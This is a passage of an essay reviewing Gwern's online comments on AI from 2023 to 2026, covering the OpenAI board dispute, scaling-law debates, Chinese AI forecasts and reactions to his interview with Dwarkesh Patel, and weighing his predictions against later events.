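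Gwern was more willing to concede points to Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who had written a critical web page about language models. Shalizi complained that "attention", the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of a text, gives some weight to every part. Gwern replied on 5 June that researchers had called it "soft" attention for this reason, and that the "hard" kind, which ignores some parts, was more difficult to train and worked less well. Shalizi also described the models as Markov processes, in which the next piece of text depends only on a limited stretch of what came before. Gwern agreed but called this "a red herring", because methods that remove the limit hadn't produced anything dramatically different.

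### The OpenAI board

Gwern's most influential comment of 2023 was probably one on Hacker News about OpenAI. On 17 November the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) reproduces the board's statement. Four days later the *New York Times* reported that Altman had clashed with a board member, Helen Toner, over a research paper she had co-written.

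Gwern argued that the paper was a pretext. The board had six members, and neither side had enough votes to appoint more. If Toner left, Altman could expect three of the remaining five votes, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. He could then add friendly directors and keep a permanent majority on the only body that could dismiss him. But Sutskever sided with Toner and two other directors, and the four acted first. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the comment on his blog on 22 November, and a reader recommended Gwern's account in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Before Altman's ouster, OpenAI's board was divided*.

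Gwern continued the argument on LessWrong under *OpenAI facts from a weekend*. A reader asked why the board had acted so hastily, since a 3–3 vote would presumably have left Toner in place. Gwern answered that Altman would have avoided an open vote and pressed her to leave quietly.

The *New Yorker* soon supported part of this, reporting that Altman had approached board members one by one about replacing Toner, and that some thought he had misrepresented their colleagues' views. A person familiar with Altman's side said he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate anyone. The plan for a permanent majority remains Gwern's inference from the voting arithmetic.

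Gwern first wrote that the clash over Toner "explains everything", which was too strong. The *Washington Post* later reported that senior employees had gone to the board with separate complaints about how Altman treated staff, and Gwern added these to his account as they came out. He also predicted who would leave or take a clearly smaller role by the end of the year, giving a 90% chance for Sutskever and 75% for the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Both left in 2024, and Gwern won a $1,000 bet on Murati.

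## Scaling limits, Chinese AI and the spread of the comments, 2024 to 2026

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. The following month Gwern, in *Is OpenAI OK?*, asked whether the company had lost what made it special. He argued that OpenAI had beaten richer rivals in 2020 because a few of its researchers had the taste to bet on scaling before almost anyone else, and most of them had since left. By 2024 anyone with enough money could copy the approach, so OpenAI might keep growing for years on old ideas and then miss the next important one. Gwern thought that either the departures made little difference or the company was already dying and nobody had noticed, with few possibilities in between.

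A reader on Hacker News proposed a middle course, in which money, engineering and data would be enough. Gwern replied that a company that was coasting might still build human-level AI, but probably wouldn't be first. Returning to RLHF, he argued that OpenAI had never meant to damage ChatGPT's poetry, so the damage suggested that the company didn't understand its own training method. He added that the same mistake might be holding back other abilities that no test measures.

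Events roughly followed the middle course. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, so the company hadn't run out of ideas. But Anthropic, which Gwern thought might overtake it, caught up, and as of late 2026 those two companies and Google make the strongest public models.

### Diminishing returns

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from their efforts to build newer models. The economist Scott Sumner had expected something like this. In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, he doubted that someone who had fully absorbed ten good economics books would know even twice as much economics after reading a hundred more.

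Gwern answered in the comments under Sumner's post and later put the replies on Gwern.net. The exchange began outside the three sites, but it continued arguments Gwern had been having on Twitter, and one of Sumner's questions was about a tweet.

Gwern mainly argued that the returns had diminished from the start. Researchers had measured how fast they diminished and used the resulting curves to design their models. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of a model's prediction error. From a starting error of 100, three such increases bring it to 90, 81 and about 73. Each step uses ten times as much compute as the last and removes less error, so a model that reaches 73 on the third step is performing as predicted. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern wrote that people who use the phrase really mean results worse than the known curves predict, such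 as an error of 78 on that step.

The reports about Orion hinted at a miss but were too vague to show what had gone wrong. Gwern listed several possibilities:

- Training had broken down.
- The model had trained normally but predicted text less well than it should.
- It predicted text well but did no better on tests of reasoning.
- It did better on tests, but users didn't find it more useful.
- OpenAI hadn't used enough compute. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had each taken about a hundred times more, and after an increase of only ten times nobody should be surprised by a modest improvement.

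The last explanation now looks at least partly right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that it was trained with roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

By then developers could also improve a finished model's results by giving it more compute to work through each problem. Willison (2024) quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But Clark said scaling was continuing through this second method, which OpenAI used for o3, the successor to o1.

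This method has diminishing returns too. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rises smoothly as compute increases, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the amount of compute. Gwern wouldn't dispute this, but he disagreed with the sceptics about whether small gains are worth a rapidly rising price. The curves can't settle that, because they measure prediction error or test scores, not the value of the improvement.

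### Running out of text

Sumner's doubts were about data in particular. Gwern thought that Sumner and the researchers he had spoken to might have misunderstood each other, because an outsider who hears "more data" may imagine 10% or 50% more, when the researchers meant ten or a hundred times more.

They probably also had in mind Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind result which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Smaller models trained on more text turned out to be surprisingly good and much cheaper to run. Gwern credited this with much of the fall of more than 99% in the price of using a language model.

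On Twitter in April 2023, Gwern (2023) had mocked the "data shortage" as an excuse, because the world's stock of data grows every year and models get better at learning from a given amount. He told Sumner that developers reported training on a few million books, while Google Books had closer to a few hundred million books' worth of text. Common Crawl, the public web archive that most developers used, left out Twitter. He said developers could also license newspaper archives or pay graduate students $20 an hour to write.

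The last suggestion, hiring writers, can fill particular gaps but can't supply most of the text. At $20 an hour and a thousand words an hour, a billion dollars buys 50 billion words, less than a quarter of what GPT-3 trained on. The general point has held up, since models have kept improving for years after critics said that the text had run out.

### Compute or ideas?

Anthropic published more awkward evidence in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on OpenAI's scaling curves in 2020, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better methods accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which finished training in 2022,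 took about 2 × 10²⁵. If that is right, some of the best models of 2026 used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4.

Gwern had already answered this kind of evidence on Twitter in 2023, when people cited studies that divided the credit for progress between hardware and ideas. On 12 March he compared this to arguing that Nvidia's A100 chips did little for the language model LLaMA because people can now run it on a MacBook, which is possible only because somebody first trained it on the expensive chips. In April he wrote that "the ideas are caused by compute investments". Researchers find better methods by running many experiments, and they often ignore a good method until the hardware is powerful enough to show its value.

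Kaplan partly agrees, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab that lost half its chips could still train a model of the same size, but its researchers could run fewer experiments and would probably find fewer improvements. So compute can matter a lot even when the final training runs are fairly small.

But this claim differs from the scaling hypothesis, which is about networks of *known* design. It is also much harder to test, because nearly everyone who has ideas about neural networks also has computers. On 11 April 2023 Gwern went through a list of celebrated inventions, including the transformer design behind GPT-3, and judged each one either replaceable or useful mainly because it made scaling possible or cheaper. This understates their value. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms became about six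 times more efficient each year, or 216 times over three years, which is more than the increase in compute that Gwern associated with a new GPT generation.

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, suggests a way to reconcile the two. Lu reads the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", an abstract measure of the work that goes into a model, regardless of how efficiently real machines do it. The law can then hold while the resources needed in practice depend on efficiency, and developers need repeated efficiency gains to keep moving along the curve. On this reading, scaling up known designs explains less of the progress since 2022 than Gwern's earlier comments suggest.

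### China before DeepSeek

Gwern was much more sceptical about Chinese AI than about scaling. On 30 January 2023 Gwern (2023) listed about a dozen Western results from the previous year, including ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and asked whether anyone could name even three equally important Chinese ones. The Chinese search company Baidu was preparing a chatbot. He expected it "to suck" because Baidu's language models had come nowhere near GPT-3 and the company lacked OpenAI's three years of data on which answers people prefer.

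Gwern also thought Chinese hardware was falling further behind after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. He added that Chinese companies kept their data to themselves, and that much of it concerned shopping or national security and wouldn't help to train a general-purpose model. He allowed that China might lead in face recognition but doubted that this mattered much.

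In March he complained that people who warned of an arms race couldn't point to any major Chinese research. When someone said China was only a few years behind, Gwern replied, "That's what 'failing' looks like." In April he asked why a researcher would move to a country under a chip embargo to work on a system that might be shut down as soon as it seemed to break the censorship rules. In May he doubted that Chinese organisations could pool their resources, and compared the fear of Chinese AI to the wartime fear of a Nazi atomic bomb.

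Asking for three named results was fair, and better than arguing from impressions of national character. But the answer depends on which results are already famous among English speakers, so this test would be slow to detect a laboratory that was just starting to do good work.

### Three tests for Chinese AI

Gwern had noted in a tweet that some advanced chips were selling at low prices in Chinese wholesale markets. Sumner asked whether this meant that demand was low or that people were evading the sanctions. Gwern thought it was mostly low demand. In *The State of Chinese AI*, a lightly edited version of his reply, he sketched what he called "an extreme bear case".

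He guessed that mainland China already had hundreds of thousands of H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, but in scattered lots of a few dozen or a thousand. He thought the embargo worked by making it hard for any one company to build a huge data centre and train a single model in it for three months. Chinese companies therefore competed to run small models cheaply, made almost no profit and copied Western products. He didn't expect lifting the embargo to change much, because founders could lose their homes if a start-up failed and nobody wanted to take a political risk. Chinese companies would match any given Western achievement, but the leaders would have moved on by then, and catching up might get harder each time.

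Gwern said he didn't necessarily believe all this too strongly, since China was far away and he knew no Mandarin. He gave readers three dates on which to check it.

Gwern's six-month test came due in May 2025. The first question was whether people were reading research papers in Mandarin or English, and the second was where the latest result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from. The papers were in English, but so were the important Chinese ones, so the first half of the test was almost impossible to fail. The second half went badly for Gwern. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to o1 in ability, and explained how it had trained it, mainly by rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. OpenAI had shown that such models were possible but kept its method secret, so researchers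 around the world set out to reproduce DeepSeek's version.

Two months earlier, Gwern had dismissed DeepSeek's models by name as good only for some things. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, in about two months on some 2,000 chips. That cluster was far smaller than the 100,000-chip data centres Gwern had in mind, but it was enough to get close to the leaders.

Gwern correctly predicted that in twelve months' time, in November 2025, the best AI data centre would be outside mainland China. The largest known AI data centres were then in the United States, including the one that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis.

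In May 2026, eighteen months later, no Chinese model was so undeniably better than every Western one that readers used it for their most difficult tasks. American companies had the strongest models, and they still do in late 2026.

Two and a half out of three is a good score, but the questions were easy for Gwern's side because they were only about who is in first place. A country six months behind counts the same as one ten years behind. Gwern had ridiculed the idea that China was always "just six months behind". In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. So the people he was mocking were wrong that China would leap ahead but about right on the size of the gap. If each round of catching up were getting much harder, one might have expected the gap to widen to years, but it hasn't.

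The size of the gap matters for policy. Later in November 2024, Gwern argued on LessWrong that China meant to follow quickly and cheaply instead of racing, so an American rush might create the race it was meant to win. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reprinted nearly all of the thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gwern had relied on Steve Hsu, a physicist and long-time China hawk, who had compared Chinese scientific culture to a mafia. A commenter under Larks's post called Gwern's account a "somewhat lossy reflection" of what Hsu had said. Hsu had also reported "quiet confidence" among Chinese scientists and investors that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. People that confident may well choose to follow instead of lead, but they haven't given up. DeepSeek's success two months later fits Hsu's account better than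 Gwern's bear case.

### Writing for the models

Gwern's comments often reached people who had never seen the original thread. *You Should Write More Online* began as a LessWrong comment in August 2024, went up on Gwern.net and appeared the same month on Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. In it, Gwern advised writers to publish openly online at a time when many were taking their work offline or putting it behind paywalls, partly to keep it away from AI companies.

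People who withdraw their writing keep later models from learning their knowledge, tastes and values. The effect may last, because developers increasingly use one model's output to train the next. Gwern said he would pay to have his website included, and he put heavily documented code online so that future models would suit his way of working. He reported that language models could already imitate his style and recognise his anonymous comments. Some models produced a mentor character called "Gwern", which the writer janus traced to Gwern's early, sympathetic descriptions of GPT-3.

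Few writers can expect a similar result. Someone who publishes a million words contributes one ten-millionth of a training set of ten trillion words. Gwern had written a great deal about what language models are like at a time when hardly anyone else was doing so. The advice makes more sense for someone who knows an obscure subject well than for someone who comments on the news.

Writers also can't choose what a model learns from them. Gwern warned of this using the example of Sydney, the Bing chatbot, whose strange conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose became part of later models' training data about AI. A model that recognises an author's style can also identify someone who wanted to stay anonymous. Gwern accepted that risk, but being identified may do more harm to other people.

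### The alarm of January 2025

In January 2025 people who worked at OpenAI, or said they did, were tweeting excitedly about unspecified progress inside the company. Gwern offered an explanation on LessWrong, suggesting that a reasoning model such as o1 might be most valuable as a source of training data for its successor. The model attempts a hard problem many times, and when one attempt succeeds, developers can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. The new model can then solve harder problems, which supply better training data. Gwern compared this to the steady improvement of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and suggested that OpenAI's staff might think they had reached the point where each improvement would lead to the next.

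The comment spread on Twitter and frightened many readers. Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, rightly urged them to be much less alarmed. Gwern was trying to explain the excited tweets that had already appeared, so anyone who took his comment as confirmation was counting the same tweets twice. He had no inside information, and his explanation would have sounded just as plausible if OpenAI's employees were merely promoting their company.

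The method itself worked. Later that month DeepSeek reported that training smaller models on R1's solutions had made them much better at reasoning. This shows that a strong model can be used to improve a weaker one, but not the frightening part, that each model can train a successor better than itself, over and over.

### Reactions to the Patel interview

Gwern's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published in November 2024, drew a long and mixed discussion on Hacker News. One reader said Gwern's essay on sunk costs had kept him from getting a tattoo he no longer wanted but had paid a deposit for. Others were struck by how little Gwern lived on, though some pointed out that he had savings from early Bitcoin.

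The harshest critics thought that Gwern was a populariser with second-hand knowledge. One brought up an old Hacker News exchange about a standard example in computer science, strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise all such strings, because it eventually loses count. The critic said that Gwern had put the example in the wrong class of formal language, and that no expert would make that mistake. Defenders answered that the label did not affect Gwern's argument that neural networks succeed at many practical tasks even if they fail at some formal ones. People lose count of long strings too. The defenders had the stronger argument about AI, though the error, if Gwern made it, is fair evidence about his training.

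When a reader complained that a linked page didn't support Gwern's claim about Isaac Newton's view of progress, Gwern pointed to the passage that did.

Several people disliked the "AI voice", which belonged to Patel's friend Chris Painter. Gwern recalls that Painter responded by making a T-shirt that read "I AM NOT GWERN". The interview changed Gwern's life more than any comment had. Its closing appeal brought in offers of housing and at least $100,000 in donations over the next few years, and in May 2025 he began spending much more time in the San Francisco Bay Area.

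Gwern remembers the early reactions to the interview as uniformly positive, though those in the Hacker News thread were not. He was going by people who told him they had seen it, and they were more likely than most to have enjoyed it. When clips resurfaced on Twitter in mid-2026, he found most of the comments extremely negative.
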